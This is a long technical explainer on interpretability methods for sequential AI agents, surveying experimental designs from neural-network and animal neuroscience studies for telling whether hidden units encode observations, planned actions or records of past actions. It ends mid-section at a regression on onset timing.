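# Testing whether the hidden units of sequential AI agents encode observations or their own actions

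## What it means for a hidden unit to encode an observation or an action

A sequential agent is a computer program that acts one step at a time, such as a neural network that plays a video game or a language model that runs searches and edits files until it finishes a task. At each step, the agent receives an observation (a frame of the game, a search result) and outputs an action (a move, a tool call). In between, the network computes many numbers. Each place in the network that holds one of these numbers is a hidden unit, and the number it holds at a given step is its activation.

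Neural network researchers often want to know what a hidden unit encodes, meaning what its activation stands for. For an agent, the most basic question is whether the activation follows what the agent observes, what it does, both, or neither. Suppose a unit is active whenever a game-playing agent turns left. The unit may respond to a wall on the right, or it may help select the left turn. Editing the unit changes the agent's information about its surroundings in the first case and its next move in the second. Neuroscientists have long faced the same problem with animals that act on what they see, and many of the methods for artificial agents come from their work.

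### The agent loop

An agent differs from an image classifier in that its outputs change its later inputs. Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, call this a sensory-motor feedback loop. Write $o_t$ for the observation at step $t$, with any reward counted as part of it, and $a_t$ for the action. A recurrent neural network carries a list of activations, the hidden state $h_t$, from each step to the next and updates it by the rule

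$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}).$$

A policy then uses the hidden state to assign a probability to each possible action and samples one, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$. Because the network computes $h_t$ before this sampling, $h_t$ can contain information about which actions are likely, but not about the randomness in the sampling. The sampled action can first affect the hidden state at step $t+1$.

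In one example task, a cue flashes for one step, at a random time, on the left or right of a recurrent agent's screen. Some steps later the agent presses a left or right button, and it earns a reward if the button matches the cue. The reaction delay, which is the number of steps between cue and press, varies between trials (passes through the task). If the cue comes at step 12 and the press at step 19, then $h_{12}$ is the first hidden state that can reflect the cue, the policy samples the press based on $h_{19}$, and $h_{20}$ is the first state that can hold a record of the press.

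### Why the hidden state has to cover past actions too

In this task the agent needs to remember only the cue. Most partially informed agents, whose current observation leaves out something they need, must also keep track of their own actions. Ring World, a test environment in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2023), shows why. The agent steps clockwise or counter-clockwise around a ring of ten positions. One position shows a 1 and the other nine show a 0. After observing 1, 0, 0, the agent could be two places to either side of the marked position, and it needs to remember its last two moves to determine which side it is on. The moves alone are not enough either, because they give only the agent's displacement from an unknown starting point.

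The general version of this argument uses the belief, the probability that a well-informed observer would assign to each possible state of the world given everything the agent has seen and done. After action $a$ and new observation $o'$, Bayes' rule updates the belief $b$ to

$$b'(s') \propto O(o' \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s),$$

where $T$ gives the chance that action $a$ turns state $s$ into $s'$, and $O$ the chance of seeing $o'$ in state $s'$. The action moves the probabilities around and the observation reweights them. An agent that has the belief can throw the rest of its history away and still act optimally. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, point out that the belief update and the recurrent update take the same inputs: the previous summary, the last action and the new observation.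 *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) likewise treats an agent's recurrent layer as an estimator of the state of the world.

Training does bring hidden states closer to beliefs. Lambrechts and colleagues measured the mutual information between the two, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In a T-shaped maze where a signal at the entrance tells the agent which way to turn at the far end, the belief carries 6.67 bits, and the best agents' hidden states shared around 6.5 of them. When they added state variables that had no bearing on reward, the hidden states' information about those variables fell during training. High mutual information doesn't make a hidden state equivalent to a belief, though. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo,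 Dabney and colleagues (2025) tested whether one could translate hidden states into beliefs and back without loss. Agents that learned from reward alone often failed, even when they acted optimally. Agents that also learned to predict their next observations and rewards came closer to passing.

Kulak and Garcia Ortiz (2018), in *Representation Learning in Partially Observable Environments using Sensorimotor Prediction*, measured how much action information improves sensory prediction. A simulated robot with five distance sensors wandered around a walled square while networks learned to predict its next sensor readings. Networks given only the current readings had a squared error of 0.0374, and adding a memory of earlier readings reduced it only to 0.0359. Adding the current motor command instead reduced it to 0.0056, and adding both reduced it to 0.0024. Memory therefore cut the error by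 about 4% without the motor command and by more than half with it.

### How the last action enters the network

Whether a unit can hold a record of past actions depends partly on the wiring, which one can check before running any test. The update rule above includes $a_{t-1}$, but some published agents leave it out. Schlegel and colleagues compared five designs, each in a simple recurrent cell and in a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a cell with extra machinery for holding on to information:

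- The no-action cell receives only the observation and the previous hidden state.
- The additive cell adds a term for the last action, $h_t = \sigma(W^x x_t + W^a a_{t-1} + b)$, where $x_t$ joins the observation and the previous hidden state and $\sigma$ is a squashing function.
- The deep additive cell first passes the action through a small network of its own.
- The multiplicative cell multiplies the action with the other inputs, which in effect gives every action its own weight matrix.
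- The factored cell approximates the multiplicative one with fewer weights.

Schlegel and colleagues put the multiplicative design at 38 million weights for a network of the size used on Atari games, against 2 million for the additive design. In most tasks they therefore gave the competing cells roughly equal numbers of weights, which left the multiplicative cells with fewer hidden units.

In Ring World, the multiplicative cells predicted best. Among the GRUs and simple cells that learned to use the action, the additive ones did worst, and the deep additive simple cell failed to learn. In a T-shaped maze where the agent only had to remember a signal from the start, action input made little difference, and the GRU without it did best. Schlegel and colleagues then changed the maze so that the agent had to turn and face a wall to see what was on it. In this version, the cells without action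 input could not learn the task, the additive and deep additive cells could not learn it within 300,000 steps, and the multiplicative cells outperformed them all. In a lunar-landing game with some sensor readings removed, the multiplicative GRU again learned fastest, but the additive GRU's lead over the one without action input was not statistically significant.

The designs seem to produce different codes. Schlegel and colleagues projected the hidden states from Ring World onto a plane and coloured the points by position on the ring and by last action. In the additive cell the points split strongly by last action, and they still did after 500,000 training steps. In the multiplicative cell they gathered by position, with only slight splits by action. The projections come from a handful of training runs and can distort distances, but they suggest that researchers would find more records of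 past actions in an additive cell than in a multiplicative one, although both receive the same information. Researchers could hardly find any in a no-action cell when the policy picks at random, because the random part of the choice can get back into the network only through its effect on later observations.

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has no recurrent hidden state. It keeps past observations and actions in its context and reads them again at every step, so its activations at step $t$ can draw on the entire record. In a language model, the emitted tokens become inputs. A transformer in the cue-and-button task could ignore the cue for six steps and then read it from the context when it presses the button. A unit that is inactive between cue and press is therefore weak evidence that the agent has lost the cue. Transformers do still form summaries of the past.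 In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained one to predict the exchanges between two simple probabilistic machines, where each machine's actions are the other's perceptions. A linear readout of the last layer explained at least 99.2% of the variance in the correct belief about each machine.

### Five things a unit may follow

Hidden units in networks like these could encode at least five things that should be considered separately, so a choice between "observation" and "action" is too coarse. The table shows where each of the five falls in the trial with the cue at step 12 and the press at step 19.

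| What the unit follows | In the cue-and-button task | When it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation | The cue, while it is on the screen | Step 12 |
| Remembered observation | The side of the cue, after it has gone | From step 13 |
| Coming action | The side the agent is about to press | Up to step 19 |
| Efference copy (a record of an action already issued) | The side the agent has pressed | From step 20 |
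| Intermediate variable | Steps since the cue, or the expected reward | Any step |

One network can contain several of these codes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) manually examined a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Its hidden state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of units laid over the board. Eight channels mainly marked where the targets, boxes or player were. Another eight gave the player's next move and almost nothing beyond it. Thirty represented moves that the player or a box would make later, 29 combined several directions of movement, and 21 could not be labelled. A "coming action" can thus be many steps away. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same kind of agent, found a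 plan that predicted moves about 50 steps ahead.

Intermediate variables are easy to overlook because they appear in neither the input nor the output. Botvinick and colleagues describe a recurrent agent that chose between quantities of two juices, a task borrowed from experiments on monkeys. Some of its units tracked the value of the option it preferred, some the value of one particular juice, and some the identity of the juice it chose. Only the identity of the chosen juice is plainly about the action. Elapsed time is another intermediate variable. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, found hidden units that together worked as a clock.

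### Why the candidates are hard to tell apart

Between steps 13 and 19, a unit that stores a left cue behaves much like a unit that prepares a left press. Similar overlap occurs in other tasks because a policy is a rule that makes actions depend on observations. In a competent agent, observations and actions are therefore correlated, and a unit that tracks one will also correlate with the other.

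Suppose left and right cues are equally common and the agent presses the matching button on 90% of trials, whichever side the cue is on. The press can then be guessed with 90% accuracy from a unit that copies the cue and has no effect on the press. The unit carries 0.53 bits of information about the press, out of a possible 1 bit. A researcher who looked only at presses would report that the unit strongly encodes the action.

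The obvious remedy is to ask what the activation says about the cue once the press is known. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, define a measure for this, conditional sensitivity:

$$\frac{I(s; r \mid n)}{H(s \mid n)}.$$

Here $s$ is the variable of interest (the cue), $r$ the activation and $n$ the rival variable (the press). The denominator is the uncertainty about the cue that remains given the press, and the numerator is the part of it that the activation removes. For the agent that is right 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and the pure cue unit removes all of it. For an agent that never errs, the press determines the cue, so the numerator and denominator are both zero and the measure is undefined. More trials of the same kind will not help, because no trial pairs a left cue with a right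 press. An experimenter can then only use the timing of the activation or change the task. More generally, an agent's ordinary behaviour reveals less about whether a unit encodes the cue or the press as the agent becomes more accurate.

The same dependence can shape what a network learns. The robot in Kulak and Garcia Ortiz's experiment turned around whenever it got too close to a wall. Networks that received no motor commands represented "wall very near" and "nothing in sight" close together. These situations have little in common except that the robot's behaviour always led from one to the other. Someone who inspected the activations and saw that the only inputs were sensor readings might think the grouping reflected the room itself.

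### Three meanings of "encode"

Even when the candidates vary separately, "this unit encodes the cue" can mean three different things. The first is that an observer can read the cue from the activation. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the cue from activations. The second is that the activation is timed to the cue, changing a fixed number of steps after the cue appears, whenever that is. Researchers check this with time-locking tests, which align trials on the cue and then on the press. The third is that the network uses the activation as information about the cue, so changing the activation would change what the agent does next.

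None of these implies the others. A unit that jumps at every press, left or right, has perfect timing but carries no information about the side. If a unit instead holds the cue's side at a steady level until the trial ends, a probe can decode the side from it, but its activity doesn't indicate when the press occurs. A unit may also carry information that nothing downstream uses. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a brain area that receives spillover from a neighbour. The area's activity tracks both the stimulus and the animal's response but has no part in producing the response. They therefore treat use as a causal question that requires interventions.

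Statistical methods can partly test whether a signal is used. According to *Granger sensori-behavioral functional taxonomy of neuronal ensemble activity*, most studies of brains examine either how neurons encode stimuli or how behaviour follows from neurons, and so miss the link between the two. Intersection information, which the toolbox *MINT* computes, isolates the part of a neural signal that relates to both the stimulus and the choice. It is better evidence of use than a probe's result, but the spillover area could still score well on it.

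Language-model agents also show a gap between what a probe can read from their activations and what they use to act. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid with a key and a locked door, reasoning in text before every move. From the activations over the last dozen reasoning tokens, a probe could predict how strongly the agent favoured one move, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (the length of the reasoning alone gave 0.64). But when they pushed the activations along a direction associated with a particular move, the agent switched to that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than after a push in a random direction. Replacing all the activations over those tokens with ones from another decision redirected the agent in 20.8% of cases. The probe and the edits are not directly comparable, since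 the probe predicted how firm the choice was and the edits aimed to change which move the agent chose. Okcu and colleagues say only that their particular edits gave little control.

Use is much easier to demonstrate in the Sokoban network. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues wiped the values that the 59 movement channels carry over from one step to the next, and the agent's success rate dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Wiping 37 randomly chosen movement channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference is not just due to the number of channels.

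### Units, features and populations

A test can target a single unit, a feature, or a population. A feature is a direction in activation space, a weighted sum of many units that the researcher treats as one variable. Researchers can find such directions with probes or with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time. A population is a group of units taken together, up to the full hidden state. Lambrechts and colleagues measured mutual information for a population, so their result does not show that any one unit tracks the belief.

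Testing single units and testing directions in activation space can give different results. Suppose one unit has activation $c + z$ and another has activation $z$, where $c$ is the side of the cue and $z$ is a large fluctuation unrelated to the task. The first unit follows the cue poorly and the second not at all, but their difference is exactly $c$. A test of single units would miss this code, while a test of directions would find it. The opposite error is also possible, because a flexible probe on a large population can extract a variable that no part of the network uses as a unit of information.

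Which object fits best is an empirical matter. In the transformer that Ehrlich and colleagues trained, the beliefs about the two machines lay in separate subspaces, each spread over many units. When the experimenters replaced one belief, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to what they should be under the new belief, though some other processes were hard to steer this way. In the Sokoban network, editing individual channels worked better than editing directions from probes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues made the agent take a different move in 53.2% of attempts by editing the channels for the player's own movement, against 20.7% with the probe directions. For the movement of boxes the gap was small, 86.3% against 82.5%.

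## Designing trials in which observations and actions come apart

If every press in a recording matches its cue, an analyst cannot tell from the sides alone whether a unit follows the cue or the press. Someone who has only a deployed agent's logs must hope that ordinary use produced some mismatches. In a laboratory, the experimenter can create them by changing the task or, with more effort, by taking control of the agent's state and inputs.

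### How little a 95% accurate agent reveals

Suppose the agent in the cue-and-button task presses the matching button on 950 of 1,000 trials. Let the cue $c$ and the press $b$ each equal −1 for left and +1 for right. If left and right are equally common, the correlation between cue and press is $r = 0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$.

Now fit a unit's activation with a regression, here the weighted sum $\beta_c c + \beta_b b$ plus noise. On the 950 correct trials $c$ equals $b$, so these trials reveal only the total $\beta_c + \beta_b$. The difference $\beta_c - \beta_b$ has to come from the 50 errors. Working out either weight takes both the total and the difference, and the estimate of the difference is poor because it rests on so few trials. Compared with a recording of the same length in which cue and press are uncorrelated, the variance of each estimated weight is larger by the factor

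$$\frac{1}{1-r^2} = \frac{1}{1-0.81} \approx 5.3.$$

The 1,000 trials are thus equivalent to about 190 trials in which the cue and the press are uncorrelated. For an agent that is right 99% of the time, the cue and the press differ in only ten trials and the factor is about 25, while for an agent that never errs the factor is infinite.

A simulated agent can easily run a million trials, which would give 50,000 errors at 95% accuracy. Imprecise estimates are therefore less of a problem than in animal research, as long as the agent makes some errors. But error trials are unrepresentative, so most experimenters would want other ways to separate the cue from the press.

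### Varying the delay

The easiest change is to vary the delay between the cue and the press. If every press came exactly seven steps after its cue, an activation that rose three steps after the cue would also rise four steps before the press. When the delay varies, a unit that responds to the cue should change a fixed number of steps after it, while a unit that prepares the press should change a fixed number of steps before the press. Varying the delay does not make the side of the cue any less correlated with the side of the press. It can also mislead when the agent stores the cue until it presses and then discards it, because a unit that holds this memory will change at the time of the press. A unit that counts steps since the cue will appear to respond to the cue even though it doesn't encode which side the cue was on.

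Many artificial agents vary little in how long they take to respond, because training rewards them for answering at once. Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, used a noisy stimulus to make response times vary. Their agents watched dots that drifted left or right among randomly moving ones, and at each step chose "left", "right" or "wait". Weaker motion led to later answers. In about 73% of the units in the recurrent layer, activation built up at a rate that depended on the strength of the motion. When Wispinski and colleagues aligned the trials to the moment of response, some units appeared to reach a threshold just before the agent answered.

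Response times were still short and varied little by animal standards, which Wispinski and colleagues attribute to the lack of neural and motor delays and noise in the simulation. Agents responded later and more accurately when training gave more weight to distant rewards. Agents trained only on noise-free dots did no better on average than a model that used a single step of motion, so noise in training seems to be part of why agents wait for more evidence. Because longer delays go with weaker motion, a unit that tracks the delay may instead be tracking the strength of the stimulus.

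The experimenter can instead impose a random delay, either by overriding the agent's actions or with a "go" signal, which adds another observation that units may encode. A long delay also gives the agent more time to compute, so its activations may differ from those after a short delay even when the cue and the press are the same. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) made a Sokoban agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, and the plan that their probes read from its activations kept improving over those steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found that such agents sometimes put off irreversible moves on their own, and that the plan changed 60% faster during these detours.

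### Cues without actions, and actions without cues

Even when the delay varies, every cue is still followed by a press. If some cues instead require the agent not to press, a unit that encodes the cue should still respond to them, while a unit that encodes the press should not. Presses without a cue should produce the opposite pattern.

Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, applied this logic to mice. A mouse saw a striped pattern on its left, its right, both sides or neither. It earned water by turning a wheel towards the stronger pattern, or by holding still if there was none. Mice sometimes held still when they should have turned, so the researchers could compare trials with the same stimulus, with and without movement. Activity began in the primary visual cortex 47 milliseconds after the pattern appeared and reached a frontal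 area at 98 milliseconds. Over the first 100 milliseconds it looked the same whether or not the mouse went on to move, so this early activity followed the stimulus. Between 150 and 200 milliseconds, activity spread across both hemispheres, but only on trials with a movement. This later activity therefore followed something to do with moving, although the wheel did not begin to turn until a median of 229 milliseconds.

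Turning the wheel normally moved the pattern across the screen, so each action produced a new observation. During imaging, Zatka-Haas and colleagues kept the pattern still for the first 0.5 to 1.2 seconds so that activity during the turn could not be a response to visual motion. For the same reason, the agent's button press in the cue-and-button task should not change the next few frames.

Comparing movement with no movement cannot show which action a unit encodes. Before the movement, the imaging could not distinguish left turns from right turns to the same stimulus. Among 1,062 neurons in the frontal area, 12.0% predicted whether the mouse would move and only 2.3% predicted which way. The widespread late activity could reflect general readiness, or fidgeting and other movements unrelated to the wheel. When the researchers silenced the primary motor cortex, one of the areas where activity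 differed most between moving and holding still, the mice turned the wheel just as often. An agent could also have a unit that signals a press regardless of which button is pressed, so a good design includes left presses, right presses and no presses.

Another way to get cues without actions is to make the action impossible. In *Task-dependent representations of stimulus and choice in mouse parietal cortex*, Pho, Goard and colleagues (2018) trained mice to lick a spout after one striped pattern but not after another, then withdrew the spout for blocks of trials. Among neurons active during the task, 88% of those in the primary visual cortex also responded when the mice could only watch, compared with 30% of those in the parietal cortex. The other 70% of parietal neurons can't be assumed to encode actions, because withdrawing the spout also removed the prospect of water and any reason to pay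 attention.

With an artificial agent, one can replace a press with "wait". This removes the executed press and the record of it in $h_{20}$, but not the preparation, which is already in $h_{19}$. Forcing a press during a blank screen adds a press that the agent did not prepare, so a unit that records presses should respond one step later, while a unit that prepares them should not.

Some agents choose actions that are never executed, even in normal operation. The game-playing agent in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) chooses an action on every frame, but a simulated motor system may delay or discard it. The designers therefore gave the agent an efference copy, an extra input that shows which command it is currently executing. Discarded commands provide trials in which the agent chose an action but did not execute it. The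 extra input is technically an observation, but an analysis should group it with the agent's actions.

### Errors

Errors separate observations from actions without any change to the task. When the agent sees a left cue and presses right, a unit that encodes the cue should take its usual value for left cues, and a unit that encodes the press should take its usual value for right presses. In the experiment by Pho and colleagues, the mice sometimes licked after the wrong pattern. Neurons in the visual cortex responded to that pattern about equally whether or not the mouse licked. Parietal neurons responded more when the mouse was about to lick, and more still when it licked after the correct pattern, so they seemed to carry both signals. The difference between patterns appeared 0.2 seconds after onset, and the difference between licking and not licking appeared at 0.8 seconds.

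The weakness of this design is that its results depend on what caused the error. Pho and colleagues warn that errors can come from impulsiveness or inattention. In an artificial agent, two common causes mislead in opposite directions. If noise inside the network turns a left cue into a right one, the units that remember the cue will also encode "right", so they will match the wrong press and look like action units. Alternatively, the network may favour the correct press but a random choice at the output may select the other one. Schlegel and colleagues, for instance, had their agents act at random 10% of the time in tasks where the agents controlled their own behaviour. On such errors, the units that prepared the correct press will match the cue and look like observation units. Recording the probability that the policy gave to each action helps to distinguish the two causes, since an improbable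 press suggests a random choice at the output, while a probable but wrong press suggests a fault before the output.

### Reversing the rule

The experimenter can break the correlation without relying on errors by reversing the rule on half the trials. For example, a blue border could mean "press the matching button" and a red border "press the opposite one". If the agent is right 95% of the time under both rules, cue and press agree on 475 blue trials and 25 red ones, or 500 of 1,000 in total. Their correlation is then 0, and the factor of 5.3 falls to 1. The table gives each variable's values on correct trials, with the rule coded as +1 for blue and −1 for red.

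| Border | Cue | Press | Rule | Cue × rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Blue | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Red | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Red | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The design adds a new variable, the rule, which units may encode. In *Rule-based modulation of a sensorimotor transformation across cortical areas*, mice switched between responding to touch and to light, and the researchers could decode the current rule from activity in motor areas before any stimulus arrived.

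The last column of the table, the product of cue and rule, is identical to the press column because the product gives the correct button. A unit that combines cue and rule on the way to a decision will therefore match the press on every correct trial, and over all 1,000 trials the product and the press correlate at 0.90. Including the product in the regression again inflates the variance of the press weight 5.3 times. Reversing the rule separates the cue from the press, but only the 50 error trials can separate the correct button from the button pressed.

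In *Robust encoding of stimulus–response mapping by neurons in visual cortex*, Jonikaitis, Xia and Moore (2025) used two opposite rules to show that neurons can change what they encode within a trial. Monkeys remembered where a cue had flashed and later had to look either at that place ("look" trials) or at a different one ("avoid" trials). While the cue was visible, the neurons' preferences for its location were almost the same under both rules (a correlation of 0.99). Late in the delay that followed, the correlation was −0.36. A decoder trained to read the cue's location from "look" trials did worse than chance on "avoid" trials (45.1%), so a simple memory of the cue can't explain the activity. A plan for a particular eye movement can't explain it under both rules either, because on "avoid" trials the monkey did not yet know where the other target would appear. On error trials the correlation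 was positive (0.22), which fits with the monkey having applied the wrong rule.

Pho and colleagues reversed their task too, retraining three mice for 7 to 11 days to lick after the other pattern. About 74% of the visual neurons kept their preferred pattern, and about 67% of the parietal neurons switched to whichever pattern now called for licking. But that pattern also earned water, so the parietal neurons could have been tracking reward rather than the action. *Thalamocortical bursts encode reward contingencies and drive associative learning* describes cells in the mouse thalamus that do track reward, with bursts that followed the rewarded stimulus through a reversal and back again. The two-button task avoids this problem if both buttons earn the same reward.

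Retraining is a bad way to reverse the rule for an artificial agent, because it changes the weights and may give a unit a new role. It's better to train one network on both rules and then freeze its weights. However, this network's codes may differ from those of the single-rule agent that the experimenter originally wanted to understand.

### Relabelling the actions

"Press left" can mean the left button or the network output that operates it. To separate them, the experimenter can swap the wiring on half the trials, so that output 1 presses the right button and output 2 the left, and show the current wiring on the screen. The agent must still press the button that matches the cue. A unit that follows the output will change sign when the wiring is swapped, but units that follow the chosen button or the cue will behave as before. To separate those two, the experimenter must also reverse the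 rule that matches cues to buttons. Units may also encode the wiring or the rule.

In *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex*, Tian, Garzón Gupta and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity in monkeys as they traced shapes with practised strokes at different places on a touchscreen, so the same stroke required different arm movements. Activity in the ventral premotor cortex depended on the type of stroke and hardly at all on its location. But activity in the primary motor cortex depended on both as the arm moved towards the starting point. When several shapes were on the screen, the premotor activity reflected the stroke the monkey was planning rather than the shape it was looking at.

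### Sampling again from the same state

The most direct way to rule out the observation as an explanation is to hold it constant while the action varies. Tian and colleagues did this with images halfway between two practised shapes. A monkey drew the same image sometimes with one stroke and sometimes with another, and its premotor activity during planning differed with the stroke.

With a simulated agent, the experimenter can restore the network and its environment exactly and sample any number of actions. Unlike the monkey experiments, though, this resampling cannot show which units prepare the press, because every sample starts from the same $h_{19}$. To find those units, the experimenter can compare activations with the policy's action probabilities, or restart before the cue and let earlier random choices lead to different states.

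Resampling works well for finding records of past actions. If the experimenter feeds each sampled press back to the network with the same next frame, any difference in $h_{20}$ must come from the press. But trained policies are usually nearly deterministic. If the policy gives one press a probability of 99%, then 1,000 samples contain about ten of the other, so it is simpler to force the rare action. Wispinski and colleagues, like many researchers, tested their agents by always taking the most probable action, which leaves no variation. Their trials with purely random dots resemble the monkeys' ambiguous images, but the dots differed from trial to trial, so different answers could reflect different dots.

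### Replaying observations with a different action

Replay makes that substitution in a recording. The experimenter feeds the recorded observations and actions back through the network, checks that the original activations reappear, and then changes a single action. If $a'_t$ replaces $a_t$, the hidden state at the next step changes by

$$\Delta_{t+1} = f(h_t, o_{t+1}, a'_t) - f(h_t, o_{t+1}, a_t).$$

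Swapping the last action fed to the network, while keeping its other inputs fixed, changes units that record that action but not units that follow only observations. The size of the change depends on how the action enters the network. In the additive cell that Schlegel and colleagues describe, the swap shifts each unit's total input by $W^a(a'_t - a_t)$, whatever the agent is observing. In the multiplicative cell, the shift depends on the observation and the previous hidden state, so the experimenter has to repeat the swap at many points in the recording. In a cell with no action input, the swap has no effect on any unit.

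In *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) substituted inputs on a larger scale, but they measured the effect on the controller's next action, not on its hidden units. At 252 moments in recorded walks by a simulated robot, they made six separate changes to the network's inputs or memory. Substituting three different depth images had no effect at all, so this checkpoint did not use the depth image in the states they tested. Erasing the memory that drives the motors and setting the 82 body and command inputs to zero each had a large effect. Fifteen of those 82 inputs were the robot's previous action, but the rest included joint positions and the direction of gravity, so the result can't show how much the controller relied on its previous action. They could have measured this by replacing only those fifteen inputs.

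A zero effect doesn't rule out an action code either. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) describes simulated agents that receive no copy of their actions and infer them from what they observe, yet could match the performance of agents that knew their actions. Replay would miss an action code inferred this way because it holds the observations fixed. To find it, the experimenter has to restore the environment, force a different action in it and feed the resulting observations to the network.

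The opposite mistake is to see an effect and conclude that the unit encodes the action alone. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to navigate houses while sensing only their own position and heading. The network also received its last action. It had no collision sensor, but a linear probe on ten of its 3,072 memory units detected with 96% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. The network could detect collisions by combining a forward move with a position that had not changed as expected. If an experimenter changed the recorded action from a turn to a forward move, the position would still be unchanged, and a collision unit might respond as though the agent had hit a wall. Swapping only the action would therefore make the unit appear to encode forward moves.

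Experimenters can separate the two by running all four combinations of two actions and two next observations. A unit that encodes the action should respond to it whichever observation comes next, and a unit that encodes the observation should respond to it whichever action came before. A collision unit should respond only when a forward action fails to produce the expected displacement. Some combinations, such as a forward move that turns the agent by ten degrees, may be impossible in the real environment, and the network may respond to them in ways it never does in normal operation.

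## Aligning activations to the times of events

When the delay between cue and press varies, the timing of a unit's activation change can show whether the unit is observation-locked (a fixed number of steps from the cue), action-locked (a fixed number of steps from the press) or mixed (in between). Researchers can distinguish these cases by averaging the activation around each event, regressing the time of the change on the reaction delay, or warping each trial's time axis until the trials match.

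The table shows two invented units in five trials of the cue-and-button task. Unit A switches on one step before the press, and Unit B switches on about halfway between the cue and the press. Both are off before the cue and stay on after switching on. The last row gives the spread (standard deviation) of each column.

| Trial | Cue to press | Cue to onset, A | Onset to press, A | Cue to onset, B | Onset to press, B |
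|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Spread | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Unit A's onsets vary by 1.7 steps when measured from the cue but not at all when measured from the press. Unit B's onsets vary either way.

These tests require careful step numbering. Preparation for a press at step $t$ can appear in hidden states up to $h_t$, and a record of the press can appear only from $h_{t+1}$ onward. If the log is off by one step, the researcher will mistake one for the other.

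### Averaging around each event

The simplest procedure is to cut a window around the cue out of every trial and average the activation across trials, then do the same for a window around the press. The next step is to split the trials into fast, medium and slow groups by reaction delay and average each group separately. If the unit is observation-locked, the three curves will coincide when aligned to the cue and separate when aligned to the press. If it is action-locked, the opposite will happen.

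Sorting matters because an average over all trials can have a shape that no single trial has. Unit A jumps from 0 to 1 in one step on every trial. Its average shows the same jump when trials are aligned to the press, but climbs gradually when they are aligned to the cue, from 0.2 at step 2 to 0.8 at step 5 and 1 at step 7.

Zareian, Zhang and Zagha (2021), in *Cortical Localization of the Sensory-Motor Transformation in a Whisker Detection Task*, give an example of each kind of neuron. Mice felt a brief push on the whiskers of one side and licked a spout for water. One neuron, in the part of the cortex that processes touch, fired a burst within 100 milliseconds of the push. Its bursts lined up across fast, medium and slow trials when the researchers aligned the trials to the push, but not to the lick. The activity of a second neuron, in a frontal motor area, ramped up and peaked in the last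 100 milliseconds before the lick, whatever the reaction time. A third neuron, in the whisker region of the motor cortex, fired a burst after the push and then kept firing until the lick.

Zareian and colleagues scored each of the 1,184 neurons they recorded by counting its spikes in the 100 milliseconds after the push and in the 100 milliseconds before the lick, and measuring how well each count could be distinguished from activity before the push. They cancelled any trial in which the mouse licked within 200 milliseconds of the push (300 in some sessions), so the two windows never overlapped. In the frontal motor area, scores for the push varied across neurons only 0.09 times as much as scores for the lick. The ratio was 0.86 in the whisker motor cortex and 0.90 in the touch area, so neurons in both areas were active in both windows.

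A unit may be active in both windows because it switches on at the cue and holds the cue's side in memory until the press, or because it responds briefly to the cue and then separately prepares the press. The curves for fast and slow trials help distinguish the two, because a memory unit stays at one level however long the delay is, while the other kind becomes inactive between the cue and the press if the delay is long enough.

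The researcher also has to align trials to the right action. The mice in this task began to move their whiskers about 100 milliseconds after the push, roughly 100 milliseconds before they licked. Zareian and colleagues think that sensations from this whisking explain part of the late activity in the touch area. A researcher would make the same mistake with an artificial agent by aligning trials to a button press when the agent had to walk to the button first. Units that encode the walking, or the changing view along the way, would then appear to prepare the press.

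### Regressing the onset on the reaction delay

One can also find the moment at which the unit changes on each trial, instead of averaging. Kase, Zimnik and colleagues (2025), in *Movement-related activity in the internal globus pallidus of the parkinsonian macaque*, did this for neurons in the pallidum, a deep brain structure that helps to control movement. Their monkeys reached for whichever of two lights came on. The researchers smoothed each trial's spikes into a firing rate and slid a 200-millisecond template along it, from the moment the light came on to the end of the reach. The first half of the template was set to the trial's lowest firing rate and the second half to its highest. They took the position with the smallest squared error between the template and the firing rate as the onset. For neurons that fired less around the movement, they inverted the rates first.

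Write $u_i$ for the number of steps from cue to onset on trial $i$, and $d_i$ for the reaction delay. The test fits the line

$$u_i = \alpha + s\,d_i + \text{noise}.$$

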